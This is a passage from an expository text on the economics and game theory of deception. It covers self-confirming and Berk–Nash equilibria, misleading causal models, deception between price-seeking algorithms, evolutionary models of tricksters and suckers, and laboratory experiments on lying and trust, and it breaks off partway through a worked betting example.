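The Receiver who never defends Normandy could stay wrong forever, because his mistake keeps him from making the one choice that would reveal it. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) describes such cases in general. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player best-responds to her beliefs, and nothing she observes contradicts them. She may still be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise. The original definition covers mistakes about other players' strategies, whereas the Receiver's mistake is about a payoff, but in both cases the player never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake.

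Suppose a newcomer stays out of a market because she expects the existing store to start a price war, when it wouldn't. Entering once would show her she is wrong, but she never enters. Her strategy is a best response to what she thinks the store would do, but not to its actual strategy, so the two strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium.

With only two players, mistakes like this lead only to outcomes that could also occur in a Nash equilibrium, provided that everyone who might play a given role has the same beliefs. If the store really did plan to fight, the newcomer would be right to stay out, and the store would lose nothing by planning to fight because it would never have to. The newcomer can therefore also stay out in a Nash equilibrium, one in which the store plans to fight.

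In a game with three players, two can hold opposite mistaken beliefs about the third. In an example based on one by Fudenberg and David Kreps, two business partners each earn 1 as long as they stay together. If either leaves, an arbitrator awards 3 to one partner and 0 to the other, without knowing who left. Each partner expects the arbitrator to favour the other, so both stay.

In every Nash equilibrium, there is some chance that a partner leaves. Let *p* be the true probability that the arbitrator would favour the first partner. Leaving would earn the first partner 3*p* on average and the second 3(1 − *p*). These add up to 3, so at least one partner would get 1.5 or more by leaving, and would leave if he knew *p*.

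An arbitrator who earns a fee while the partnership lasts could exploit this by telling each partner in private that she would side with the other. They could catch her by comparing what she told them, or one could leave and see whom she sided with. As long as neither happens, nothing they see contradicts what they believe.

### Mistakes that survive the evidence

Testing can't fully correct a player's model of the world if the model is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out the truth. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016) describes what such players end up believing and doing. Each player considers a set of possible versions of her model, labeled by a parameter θ. In equilibrium, she best-responds to the version that fits the data best, or to a mixture of versions if several fit equally well. The data come from all the players' actions.

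Esponda and Pouzo measure how badly a version fits by the quantity

*K*(θ) = E[ln(*Q*(*y*) / *Q*θ(*y*))],

where *Q*(*y*) is the true probability of an outcome *y* and *Q*θ(*y*) is its probability according to version θ. The average, E, is taken over the situations and actions that occur in equilibrium. *K* is zero if the version gives the right probabilities in all of them, and positive otherwise. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that someone who applies Bayes' rule within a wrong model ends up believing the versions with the lowest *K*.

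In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor overrates criticism because students tend to do better after an unusually bad performance, whatever he says. A dishonest seller can exploit the same mistake. Suppose a patient's pain averages 8 on bad days and 4 on good days, and each day is equally likely to be bad or good regardless of the day before. The seller offers her a worthless tonic only on bad days. She thinks that, apart from random variation, tomorrow's pain will equal today's plus an effect that depends on whether she takes the tonic.

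Her pain averages 6 the next day, whether or not she takes a dose. So it falls by 2 after a bad day with the tonic and rises by 2 after a good day without it. The best-fitting version of her model has these two effects, so she thinks the tonic spares her 4 points of pain. If avoiding a point of pain is worth 1 euro to her, she will pay up to 4 euros for a dose.

Suppose she becomes suspicious and skips the tonic on one bad day in three. Three-quarters of her days without it are now good days, after which her pain rises by 2, and a quarter are bad days, after which it falls by 2. On average, her pain rises by 1 after a day without the tonic. She still credits the tonic with a fall of 2, so she concludes that it spares her 3 points. Unlike the newcomer who never enters the market, she has tested her belief, but she misread the result.

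She could correct herself by comparing bad days with the tonic to bad days without it, since her pain averages 6 after both. Her records would allow this comparison, but she has no reason to make it, because in her model the tonic has the same effect every day. The seller has a reason to refuse her on good days, since her average change after a dose would be zero if he sold her the tonic every day.

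In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player best-responds to the version of her own model that best fits the data, though even that version may be far from the truth. If every player's model includes the truth and the data are rich enough to identify it, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Special cases include Jehiel's analogy classes and fully cursed players.

### How far can a false model distort true data?

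The patient starts with her own false model, but a deceiver can also supply one. In *Cheating with Models* (2021), Kfir Eliaz, Ran Spiegler and Yair Weiss study an analyst who uses only true data but chooses which causal model to fit to them. They ask how strongly related he can make two variables appear.

Suppose a consultant wants to show that staff training raises a shop's sales, but hours of training and sales are uncorrelated across the shops. He puts the two measures on the same scale and combines them with equal weight into a "readiness score", which has a correlation of about 0.71 with each. He then presents a causal chain in which training raises readiness and readiness raises sales. Under this model, the correlation between training and sales is the product of the correlations at each link, 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. A client who accepts the chain will expect a shop with unusually well-trained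 staff to have well above average sales, although training and sales are unrelated.

Longer chains allow larger distortions. If *r* is the true correlation and the chain contains *n* variables, including the two at its ends, the largest correlation the analyst can produce is

[cos(arccos(*r*) / (*n* − 1))]^(*n* − 1).

The formula has a geometric explanation. We can draw each variable as an arrow, so that the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Uncorrelated variables are 90 degrees apart. One intermediate variable halfway between them divides this angle into two steps of 45 degrees, and two evenly spaced variables divide it into three steps of 30 degrees. The cosine of a small angle is so close to 1 that the product of the correlations between neighboring variables grows as we add steps, even though we are multiplying more numbers.

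| Intermediate variables | Apparent correlation if the true one is 0 | Apparent correlation if the true one is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

With enough variables, the analyst can bring the apparent correlation as close to 1 as he likes, even when the true correlation is negative. These figures are upper limits, because the analyst has to find or construct variables with the right correlations. Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss also require his model to reproduce the true mean and variance of every variable, so a client who checks each variable separately will find nothing wrong.

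The client can expose the trick by checking the correlation between training and sales directly, since it is in the same data. She is wrong only about how the variables are connected. Her estimate is the best-fitting version of the model the consultant gave her, as in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but the paper studies how far he can distort that estimate, not an equilibrium between the two of them.

### Deceiving players who learn by trial and error

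A company that doesn't know its demand curve can still look for the best price by experimenting. One kind of algorithm moves the price slightly up and down in a regular rhythm and checks whether profit is higher when the price is higher. If so, it raises the average price, and if profit is lower, it reduces it. For company *i*, the rule is

*x*ᵢ(*t*) = *u*ᵢ(*t*) + *a* sin(ω*ᵢt*),

d*u*ᵢ/d*t* = (2*k*/*a*) πᵢ sin(ω*ᵢt*).

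Here *x*ᵢ is the company's price at time *t*, *u*ᵢ is the average price around which it experiments, and πᵢ is its profit. The constant *a* sets the size of the price tests, ωᵢ their frequency, and *k* the speed of adjustment. Multiplying profit by the test signal and averaging over time isolates the slope of profit with respect to the company's own price, so *u*ᵢ changes at a rate of about *k* ∂πᵢ/∂*x*ᵢ. Each company uses a different frequency, so the effects of its rivals' tests average out. Under suitable conditions, prices settle close to a Nash equilibrium even though no company knows the payoffs.

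Tang, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, show what can happen if a company learns a rival's rhythm, which they compare to a stolen encryption key. Company 2 adds company 1's test signal to its own price, multiplied by a number δ:

*x*₂(*t*) = *u*₂(*t*) + *a*[sin(ω₂*t*) + δ sin(ω₁*t*)].

When δ is positive, company 2 raises its price whenever company 1 tests a higher one, so company 1 loses fewer customers in its tests than it would if company 2's price stayed fixed. On average, company 1's price adjusts at the rate *k*(∂π₁/∂*x*₁ + δ ∂π₁/∂*x*₂) instead of *k* ∂π₁/∂*x*₁. Prices therefore settle at the equilibrium of an altered game.

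In their main example, two companies share 100 units of demand, and each unit costs 30 to make. Customers prefer company 1's product, and company 2 sells five units for every unit of money by which its price is lower. Company 2 aims for a profit of 1,000. It gradually raises δ while its profit is below the target and lowers it while its profit is above, so it needs to observe only its own profit. It reaches the target at a δ of about 0.79. Their formulas give these results, including those for an intermediate δ:

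| | No deception | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1's price | 43.3 | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| Company 2's price | 36.7 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Company 1's profit | 889 | 1,000 | 828 |
| Company 2's profit | 222 | 500 | 1,000 |

At a δ of 0.79, company 1 behaves as though raising its price by 1 would lose it about one sale, when it would really lose five if company 2's price stayed the same. Company 2's average price is a best response to company 1's, but company 1's is too high to be a best response, since it would do best to cut its price to about 47 if company 2 kept its own at 44.1. The two prices are best responses to each other only in the altered game, where company 1 loses fewer sales by raising its price than it really would.

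For any δ between 0 and 0.75, the victim also earns more than it would without deception, which Tang and colleagues call benevolent deception. This happens because company 2's best price depends on company 1's. It is halfway between company 1's price and company 2's own cost of 30, so if company 1 permanently raised its price by 1, company 2 would eventually raise its own by 0.5. When δ is 0.5, company 2 responds to tests as it would to lasting changes. Company 1's tests then accurately show the effect of a permanent increase, and company 1 earns the most it can against a rival that responds this way. Above 0.5, the tests make company 2 seem more willing to follow price increases than it is. Customers pay more in either case.

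If the companies deceive each other, both can gain. With profit targets of 1,200 for company 1 and 1,800 for company 2, prices settle at about 70 and 56, and both companies reach their targets. Each has misled the other into charging more, so the result resembles a cartel, though the companies have made no agreement.

The deception works only if prices settle down. Tang and colleagues prove that they do if the deceiver's target is attainable, δ changes slowly enough, the tests are small and fast enough, and play starts close enough to where it will end up. In the example with one deceiver, δ must stay below 1.5. Company 2 could in principle reach any positive profit target, but higher targets push δ closer to 1.5 and shrink the range of starting points from which prices converge. The journal version, *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2025), adds that it is generally difficult to check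 in advance whether a target is attainable, so a company that sets its target too high may destabilise the market.

Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems*, extend the analysis to any number of companies, which may use tests of different sizes and adjust at different speeds. The deceiver must then know the size of the victim's tests as well as their rhythm. With a single deceiver, the adjustment process is stable for a fixed δ between −1 and 1. They also prove that the resting point is a true Nash equilibrium of the altered game if δ is between −2 and 2 but not zero, provided the equations for the resting point have a unique solution. When δ is positive, the victim behaves as though the deceiver's product were less appealing than it really is, and a negative δ has the opposite effect. Deceivers with popular products have more influence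 because their prices affect the victim's sales more.

This method fails in games where the victim's profit has zero slope with respect to the deceiver's price at exactly the points where it has zero slope with respect to the victim's own price. Adding one slope to the other then doesn't move the resting point. The two-company market never meets this condition.

This is deception only in a slightly loose sense, since an algorithm that follows a profit slope doesn't need to believe anything about its rival. But its owner would be wrong to trust the slope, and could find out why by comparing the two companies' prices. Company 2's price rises and falls with each of company 1's tests, which it would barely do in an honest market. The algorithm doesn't detect this because it tracks only its own company's profit.

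## Would the deceived not learn or die out?

The company whose rival interfered with its price tests earns a lower profit, which gives it a reason to find out why. Most of the victims described so far have a similar reason, since their mistakes make them lose money or battles. Critics' best argument against every model in which a player can be systematically deceived is that such losses should teach the victims to change their beliefs. Those who don't learn should run out of money, soldiers or offspring, while others copy more successful players. Either way, only players whom nobody can fool would remain, and play would return to Nash equilibrium.

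In the Fortitude example of Crawford's model, four announcements in ten lead the believer to leave Calais open to attack, so in a dozen games he would have four or five chances to learn from this mistake. If he never learned, selection could still remove him. Suppose each kind of Receiver leaves successors in proportion to 2 minus his average loss. Believers lose 0.8 and sophisticated Receivers 0.2, so believers leave 1.2 successors for every 1.8 that sophisticated Receivers leave. Believers start with 50 per cent of the population and sophisticated Receivers with 30 per cent, but if the losses stayed the same, sophisticated Receivers would outnumber believers by about 35 to 1 after ten generations.

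However, once sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, every kind of Receiver loses the same 0.6, so selection stops working against believers. Crawford suggests that sophisticated and naive players could coexist in the long run, though nobody would gain from deceiving the naive ones any more. But if being sophisticated takes some effort, sophisticated players do slightly worse than believers in such a population, so their numbers should fall until fooling believers is worthwhile again.

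### Tricksters, suckers and the cost of skill

Conlisk (2001), in *Costly Predation and the Distribution of Competence*, built an evolutionary model around this kind of cost. Members of a population prey on one another, but the skill to do so is costly to acquire. "Tricksters" and "suckers" can coexist in the long run. When they do, every surviving level of skill must earn the same amount after its cost, because otherwise the more successful levels would spread.

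Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019) constructs a similar population for Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The more skilled of two players always tricks the other into playing Rock and plays Paper herself. Players of equal skill choose at random and average 0.

With only two levels, tricksters and suckers would coexist only by coincidence. If a share *x* of the population are tricksters and their skill lowers their payoff by *c*, a trickster earns 1 − *x* − *c* on average and a sucker earns −*x*. These are equal only if *c* is exactly 1. If *c* were lower, everyone would acquire the skill, and if it were higher, nobody would.

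Three levels can coexist over a range of costs. Suppose level 1 costs nothing, level 2 costs 0.6 and level 3 costs 1.3. By moving from level 1 to level 2, a player turns her draws against level 1 into wins and her losses against level 2 into draws. She gains 1 in each case, so the two levels earn the same if together they make up 0.6 of the population. By the same reasoning, levels 2 and 3 must together make up 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7. The shares are therefore 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4:

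| Level | Share | Average winnings | Cost of skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

If a fourth level cost 2.1, a player who reached it would win every game but finish with 1 − 2.1 = −1.1, so nobody would acquire it. Everyone would be better off if nobody had acquired any skill, since the wins and losses cancel out and only the costs remain.

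Conlisk found that raising the cost of a level doesn't change the share of the population at that level. If level 3 cost 1.4 instead of 1.3, levels 2 and 3 would have to make up 0.8 of the population, while levels 1 and 2 would still make up 0.6. The shares of levels 1, 2 and 3 would become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A fine on the most skilled tricksters would therefore leave their number unchanged and turn some suckers into moderately skilled tricksters.

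The suckers in this example could protect themselves by rolling a die to choose their moves. A level-1 player who did this would average 0 against everybody, with nothing deducted for skill, so she would do better than everyone else and her successors would take over. Heller and Mohlin's model doesn't include such a player. Its suckers always best-respond to what the deceiver makes them believe, and no belief makes rolling a die the only best response. Tricksters and suckers can therefore coexist only if nobody uses the safeguard available to every player in a zero-sum game.

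### When does deceiving people pay?

Heller and Mohlin's main results concern games in which people can gain by cooperating. Each member of their population has a level of skill and a set of preferences. She acts on her preferences, but how fast her type spreads depends on her material payoff minus a penalty for her skill. When two people of different levels meet, the more skilled one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences and can make him believe anything about what she will do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium of the game those preferences define.

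Suppose two people earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. People in a population can have preferences that lead them to cooperate with each other and to defect against anyone they see is planning to defect. An undisguised defector then earns only 1, so a defector can exploit these people only by deceiving them.

If the skill to do this costs 0.3 and works a quarter of the time, a deceiver gains 0.25 × (4 − 3) = 0.25 on average. This is less than the skill costs, so her type dies out. If the skill worked half the time, she would gain 0.5, and deceivers would spread. Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each level by its chance of fooling somebody at the lowest level, and call the smallest ratio the effective cost of deception. If the skill in the example has the smallest ratio, the effective cost is 0.3/0.25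 = 1.2 in the first case and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 in the second. Cooperation is stable as long as the gain from defecting against a cooperator, which is 1 here, is no greater than the effective cost.

No other outcome can be stable in this game. If people regularly did worse than they could by cooperating, a few newcomers could treat everyone else as the existing members do but recognise and cooperate with each other. They would earn more and spread. The economist Arthur Robson introduced this "secret handshake" argument in 1990. Heller and Mohlin use it to show that in almost any game where people can punish each other, a stable population must play the outcome with the highest total payoff, and everyone must have the lowest level of skill. If being skilled at deception reduces people's payoffs too little for this to hold, no population is stable. They conjecture that the population would then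 cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods when people of different skill levels coexist and do worse overall.

The critics are therefore partly right, since nobody deceives anybody in these stable populations. But the potential victims have learned nothing and are as easy to fool as ever. They are safe only because a deceiver would lose more than it gained by fooling them.

"Almost any game" excludes Rock-Paper-Scissors, because several of its outcomes have the same payoffs. If we changed the payoffs slightly so that no two outcomes were worth the same, the mixture of tricksters and suckers would no longer be stable. If skill reduced payoffs as little as it does in the example, nothing stable would replace that mixture. Some psychologists and biologists think human intelligence evolved through an arms race to outwit other people. In this model, such a race occurs only in a population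 that hasn't reached a stable state or in an exceptional game like Rock-Paper-Scissors.

The stability of cooperation also depends on equals being able to see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin show that if equals sometimes can't, games like this one have no stable population, however much deception costs.

Heller and Mohlin also argue that victims can't learn what a given kind of story usually means, because each deceiver tells a different story and no victim hears more than a handful of similar ones. This explains why a victim can't interpret a particular story, but not why she trusts stories at all. A level-1 player in the Rock-Paper-Scissors example loses to a more skilled player in seven games out of ten. She could pool all the stories she has heard and conclude that she shouldn't act on any of them. Heller and Mohlin know of no satisfactory model in which victims apply Bayes'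 rule to what deceivers tell them, and leave that to future research.

### Bluffs that are rare enough to work

Dishonest signals can also persist when receivers have nothing left to learn. In *Dishonesty and the Handicap Principle* (1993), the biologists Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen argued that a signalling system can be stable if signals are honest on average. Some signallers can cheat, as long as they are rare enough that receivers do better by responding to the signal than by ignoring it.

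A mantis shrimp defends its burrow by displaying its claws, and may do so even just after moulting, when its shell is too soft for fighting. Suppose 15 in every 100 shrimps have just moulted and all 100 threaten intruders. An intruder gains 3 by attacking a soft shrimp and loses 2 by attacking a hard one. The average payoff from attacking every shrimp that threatens would be 0.15 × 3 − 0.85 × 2 = −1.25, so intruders do better to retreat. Natural selection would therefore not favour intruders that ignore threats, even though 15 per cent of the threats are empty. If more than 40 per cent were empty, intruders would do better to attack, and the bluff would stop working.

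The intruders are misled only occasionally, and they behave as if they knew exactly how many threats were empty, just as Bob does when he folds to some of Ann's weak hands. Such models therefore explain how lies survive in nature, but they do not show that anyone is systematically deceived. As with the fireflies, receivers could be wrong on average while a form of mimicry was new, but that error would not be stable.

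### New victims and pooled experience

A mistake can persist in a population even if everyone who makes it eventually learns or leaves, because newcomers keep making it. Suppose one in ten people leaves a market every year and is replaced by a newcomer who trusts everyone. Each year, three in ten of the trusting people fall for a fraud and never trust anyone again. In the long run, about 27 per cent of the population is trusting. The share stays there because, in a population of 100, about 8 trusting people learn each year, 2 more leave still trusting, and 10 trusting newcomers arrive. Swindlers would have more people to swindle if they struck less often. If only one in ten trusting people fell for a fraud each year, about 53 per cent of the population would be trusting.

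This works only if newcomers don't learn from their predecessors. Jehiel accepts that people could in principle correct their mistakes as evidence accumulates, but argues that in a complex environment they have to predict behaviour in too many situations to collect enough evidence about each. They rely on summaries instead. Passing on more summaries doesn't help if they combine cases that the deceiver treats differently. For example, a house buyer given a century of figures that leave out the price will be just as easy to fool as one given a decade of them.

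### Why would people keep grouping the wrong cases together?

A buyer who has the full records could separate the cases himself. Jehiel and Erik Mohlin's *Categorization in Games* gives a statistical reason why he might not. A narrow category contains few observations, so its average is unreliable. A broader category gives a more reliable average but mixes different cases. Jehiel and Mohlin therefore require each category to contain enough observations and the cases within it to be similar enough.

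For example, suppose sellers of expensive houses exaggerate half the time and other sellers 30 per cent of the time. A buyer has seen a great many ordinary sales but only four expensive ones. If he uses those four alone to estimate how often sellers of expensive houses exaggerate, his average squared error is 0.5 × 0.5/4 = 0.0625. If he uses the figure for ordinary sales instead, his squared error is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The figure for ordinary sales comes from the wrong category, but it gives him the better prediction until he has seen seven expensive sales, which is more than most people see in a lifetime.

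People may also use only a few categories because they can't keep track of many. In *Endogenous Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium*, Jehiel and Giacomo Weber let players sort games into a fixed number of groups to minimise their errors in predicting their opponents. The groups affect how everyone behaves, which in turn affects which groups are best.

The observer who judges people by eye contact shows how a limit like this can keep a deception going. Suppose she can keep only two sets of figures. Out of every 1,000 encounters with manipulators, 495 are in the street, where they never make eye contact, and 495 are at work, where they do so a quarter of the time. In the other 10 they ask her for a loan, and always make eye contact. Her total squared errors under the three possible groupings are:

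| Situations she groups together | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Work and loans | 5.5 |
| Street and loans | 9.8 |
| Street and work | 15.5 |

Grouping loans with work gives her the best predictions overall. She then expects manipulators to make eye contact in 26 per cent of the encounters in that group, and she applies the same rate to requests for loans. If 30 per cent of people are genuine and always make eye contact, she gives somebody who looks at her while asking for a loan a 62 per cent chance of being genuine. That is above the 60 per cent she needs to trust him, but the true chance is still 30 per cent. The grouping therefore fails in the few encounters where a mistake is expensive.

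This would change if loan requests were more frequent. With 100 of them in every 1,000 encounters, and 450 encounters each in the street and at work, she would do best to put loan requests in a group of their own. She would then see that eye contact didn't show whether somebody asking for a loan was genuine. But if manipulators responded by not making eye contact when they asked for loans, these requests would look just like encounters in the street. She could group the two together without making any errors, and eye contact would again seem to prove that somebody was genuine, so the manipulators could go back to using it.

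Jehiel and Weber call groupings that undermine themselves in this way self-repelling, and find that a stable outcome then requires a mixture of groupings. Other groupings lead to behaviour that makes them the best choice, so several can last. Learning to group situations better therefore doesn't always end deception.

### Which mistakes last?

The objection is strongest when the same people often face the same decision, see the result each time and can tell the relevant cases apart, as intruders into computer networks often can.

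The Germans in 1944 could not learn this way, because the Allies had already landed by the time they understood the trick. The objection is weak against a deception that needs to work only once. It does apply to the habit of believing an enemy's preparations, which armies have had many chances to unlearn. But each new trick looks different from the last, and most of the preparations an army sees are real.

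Repetition alone doesn't protect people either. The patient who buys the worthless tonic sees evidence every day, but the seller can deceive her for years unless someone else shows her the one comparison that would expose him.

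## What do experiments show about who gets deceived?

Laboratory experimenters can work out what a Receiver should have believed, given how the Senders in the room behaved, and compare it with what he did, which nobody can do for the German staff in 1944. They can make this comparison because they set the payoffs and record every message and response.

### Telling the truth until it matters

During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured radio transmitters from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. The Germans used them to send Moscow accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would still trust the network when they had an important lie to send. Ettinger and Jehiel built a game around this tactic in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2020).

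A Sender and a Receiver play together for twenty periods. In each period, the computer picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and shows it only to the Sender, who reports it truthfully or falsely. The Receiver then chooses any number from 0 to 1 and learns the truth. He earns 1 minus the squared distance between his number and the truth, and a human Sender earns the squared distance, so their interests are wholly opposed. The Receiver maximizes his expected earnings by choosing the probability he assigns to 1. If he hears "1" and chooses 0.7, he is acting as if the message has a 30 per cent chance of being false. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other.

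Two in every ten Senders were machines that always told the truth. The other eight were people, who had to lie between nine and eleven times in the twenty periods but could choose when. Receivers knew that human Senders lied half the time on average, but the experimenters didn't tell them what those Senders wanted. Each group played five rounds, with new random pairs in each. The experiment and its variants involved 417 people, mostly students in Paris.

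Ettinger and Jehiel compare the results with the game's sequential equilibrium, a close relative of perfect Bayesian equilibrium. A single lie proves that the Sender is human. From then on, the Receiver ignores her messages and chooses 0.5, so her main decision is when to lie first. In equilibrium, a Receiver who has seen no lie acts as though the chance of one is 0.386, 0.309, 0.204, 0.083 and 0.354 in the first five periods. Over those periods, a Sender who lies immediately earns

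(1 − 0.386)² + 3 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 ≈ 2.38,

and one who waits until the fifth period earns

0.386² + 0.309² + 0.204² + 0.083² + 5 × (1 − 0.354)² ≈ 2.38.

She is therefore willing to randomise, and she tells the truth four times and then lies with a probability of about 14 per cent. This tactic can't be much more common in equilibrium, because if more than a quarter of human Senders used it, they would outnumber the machines, and a Receiver who had heard four true messages should expect the fifth to be false.

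In the experiment, 28 per cent of human Senders used this tactic. Almost none told the truth in all five periods, so after four true messages the chance of a lie was about 0.224/(0.224 + 0.2), or 53 per cent. Receivers on average acted as though it was about 29 per cent. With payoffs multiplied by 100, as in the laboratory, Senders who used the tactic earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier. These Senders systematically deceived the Receivers, who underestimated the chance of a lie when a lie would reduce their payoff most.

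### Why most Receivers trusted the fifth message

A Receiver who reasons coarsely knows that human Senders lie half the time on average, and assumes that the chance of a lie is 50 per cent in every period. He therefore expects a human to tell the truth four times in a row with probability 1/16, whereas a machine always would. After four true messages, he thinks the Sender is a machine with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) = 0.8, so he puts the chance of a lie in the fifth period at only 10 per cent.

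Most Receivers behaved roughly like this. Among those who had heard four true messages, 57 per cent never lowered their trust in the Sender from one period to the next, up to and including the fifth. Another 24 per cent became more trusting up to the fourth period and then became cautious.

To fit these results, Ettinger and Jehiel assume in their analogy-based model that a quarter of the people in each role are rational and the rest are coarse. A coarse Sender doesn't see that her messages affect how much the Receiver trusts her later, so she may as well toss a coin each time. If she does, she follows the deceptive tactic by chance one time in 32. A rational Sender always follows it, so about 27 per cent of Senders in the model do (0.25 + 0.75/32).

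Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of rational players to match the Senders' behaviour, so the close match between 27 and 28 per cent does not test the model. Stronger evidence is that the same share fits the cautious Receivers, and that the model predicts earnings of 371 for the deceivers, who actually earned 361. The model does less well for Senders who lied earlier, predicting 235 when they earned 292. In a 2016 draft with the same title, Ettinger and Jehiel attribute this gap to Receivers who knew they were facing a human and tried to guess the right answer, as children do in Rock-Paper-Scissors, when choosing 0.5 would have been safer.

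The trusting Receivers could have protected themselves without understanding the Senders, because choosing 0.5 in each of the first five periods guarantees 675 points. The trusting Receivers could expect only 615 on average, and the cautious ones 695.

Receivers were much harder to fool once they had caught the Sender lying. On average, they then acted as if the chance of a lie was 47.5 per cent, so a Sender gained only about 5 points per ordinary period by lying instead of telling the truth. This is close to the babbling equilibrium, in which she would gain nothing by lying. The result does not support the idea that people take even a known enemy's words at face value, but it isn't a clean test, because Receivers had been told to expect lies half the time. Like the reputation models, the experiment is therefore a better model of Operation Fortitude's double agents than of its dummy army.

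### Changing the rules

Ettinger and Jehiel also ran versions with fewer machines, a more important fifth period, Receivers who knew the Senders' payoffs, and a game that ended after five periods. This table combines figures from the published paper and the draft. The first three columns of figures show how often human Senders used the deceptive tactic, and the last two show average earnings over the first five periods:

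| Version | Equilibrium | Coarse model | Observed | Deceivers earned | Earlier liars earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 14% | 27% | 28% | 361 | 292 |
| 10% machines | 7.5% | 27% | 25% | 355 | 297 |
| Fifth period counts ten times | 18% | 27% | 19% | 675 | 403 |
| Receivers know Senders' payoffs | 14% | 27% | 19% | 317 | 290 |
| Game ends after period five | 14% | 27% | 5% | 353 | 316 |

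The coarse model clearly predicts the tactic's frequency better in the first two versions, but equilibrium comes closer in the other three. The earnings are stronger evidence against equilibrium, which predicts that the tactic will earn no more than an earlier lie. Deceivers earned more in every version, although the difference in the five-period game could be due to chance. Equilibrium also predicts that the tactic will become more common when the fifth period is more important, but it became rarer.

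Neither theory explains how senders behaved in the five-period game. They chose much as if they were tossing coins, which would produce the tactic about 3 per cent of the time. This is a problem for the coarse model, because the shorter game still contains everything a deceiver needs. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge the failure and suggest that people may reason differently in a simpler game.

A sceptic could also object that the experimenters encouraged coarse reasoning by giving Receivers an average lie rate and hiding the Senders' payoffs. The version with known payoffs addresses only the second point, because its Receivers still knew the average lie rate. In its first two rounds, deceivers earned 375 and 386 points, while other Senders earned 298 and 257, so knowing that the Sender was an enemy did not at first protect Receivers.

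### Exaggeration when interests partly agree

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's pupil*, studied a milder conflict, modelled on the case of Henry Blodget, an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch who recommended internet shares to the public during the boom around 2000. He disparaged one company in private emails but kept rating it favourably while its share price fell from above $22 to about $4. Regulators later fined him and banned him from the industry for life.

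In the experiment, the Sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and sends a message from 1 to 5, and the Receiver then chooses an action from 1 to 5. He wants his action to equal the true number. She wants it to be higher by a bias of 0, 1 or 2, which both of them know. The predictions for the most informative equilibrium are:

| Sender's bias | What the Sender reveals | What the Receiver does |
|---|---|---|
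| 0 | The exact number | Matches it |
| 1 | Only whether the number is 1 | Chooses 1 if it is, otherwise 3 or 4 |
| 2 | Nothing | Always chooses 3 |

With a bias of 1, a Sender who sees 1 would like the Receiver to choose 2. She is willing to reveal the 1 because otherwise the Receiver would choose 3 or 4, which is no closer to 2. But if there were also a credible message for 2, she would send that instead, so the Receiver could not believe it. With a bias of 2, a Sender who sees 1 wants the Receiver to choose 3, and she would rather hide even the 1.

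When the bias was 0, the players told and believed the truth, as predicted. With a positive bias, Senders exaggerated in the direction that would benefit them if believed. They sent the message 1 in only 8 per cent of 208 rounds, according to Wang and colleagues in a 2006 draft. But their messages still rose with the true number, even when the bias was 2 and equilibrium predicts no connection. Experimenters call this overcommunication. Crawford points out that Receivers also trusted the messages too much, choosing higher actions than were best given how Senders actually behaved.

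The larger the bias, the less closely the Receiver's action was related to the true number, so this prediction of Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium model did hold.

Crawford finds that most of these choices fit level-k rules, in which Senders add their bias once for each step of reasoning. Messages remain informative because each Sender adds a fixed amount to the truth, at least until her message reaches 5.

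### What Senders look at when they lie

Wang and colleagues also recorded where Senders looked on the screen and how wide their pupils were, because choices alone can't show why Senders tell the truth more often than equilibrium predicts. Senders might feel guilty about costing Receivers money, or they might find it hard to work out how far to exaggerate. A guilty Sender should look at what the Receiver stands to lose, which a Sender struggling with the calculation could ignore.

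Senders spent only about half as long looking at the Receiver's payoffs as at their own. Their pupils widened when they sent false messages, and more so for larger lies. The 2006 draft takes these findings together as a sign that lying is mentally difficult, but calls the evidence hardly conclusive. Pupils also widen under stress, and a Sender can know that a false message will hurt the Receiver without studying the Receiver's payoffs. The abstract of the published version says instead that Senders looked at payoffs in a way consistent with level-k thinking.

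The published *Pinocchio's Pupil* reports that messages and eye movements together predicted the true number about twice as often as would be possible in equilibrium. With these predictions, Receivers could have earned 16 to 21 per cent more than they did. They lost money both because they trusted the messages too much and because they couldn't see the evidence that Senders gave involuntarily.

### Bets that should never take place

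People can also be gullible when nobody has told them anything. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014), in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, tested this with betting games, including the one that Crawford uses to illustrate level-k reasoning. The players receive these amounts if both of them bet:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| **Player 2** | 0 | 30 | 5 |

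As before, the states are equally likely, a refusal by either player gives both 10, player 1 knows only whether the state is C, and player 2 knows only whether it is A. Three rounds of elimination show that no bet should take place:

1. In state A, player 2 knows that she would get 0, so she refuses. (In state C, player 1 knows that he would get 20, so he is willing to bet.)
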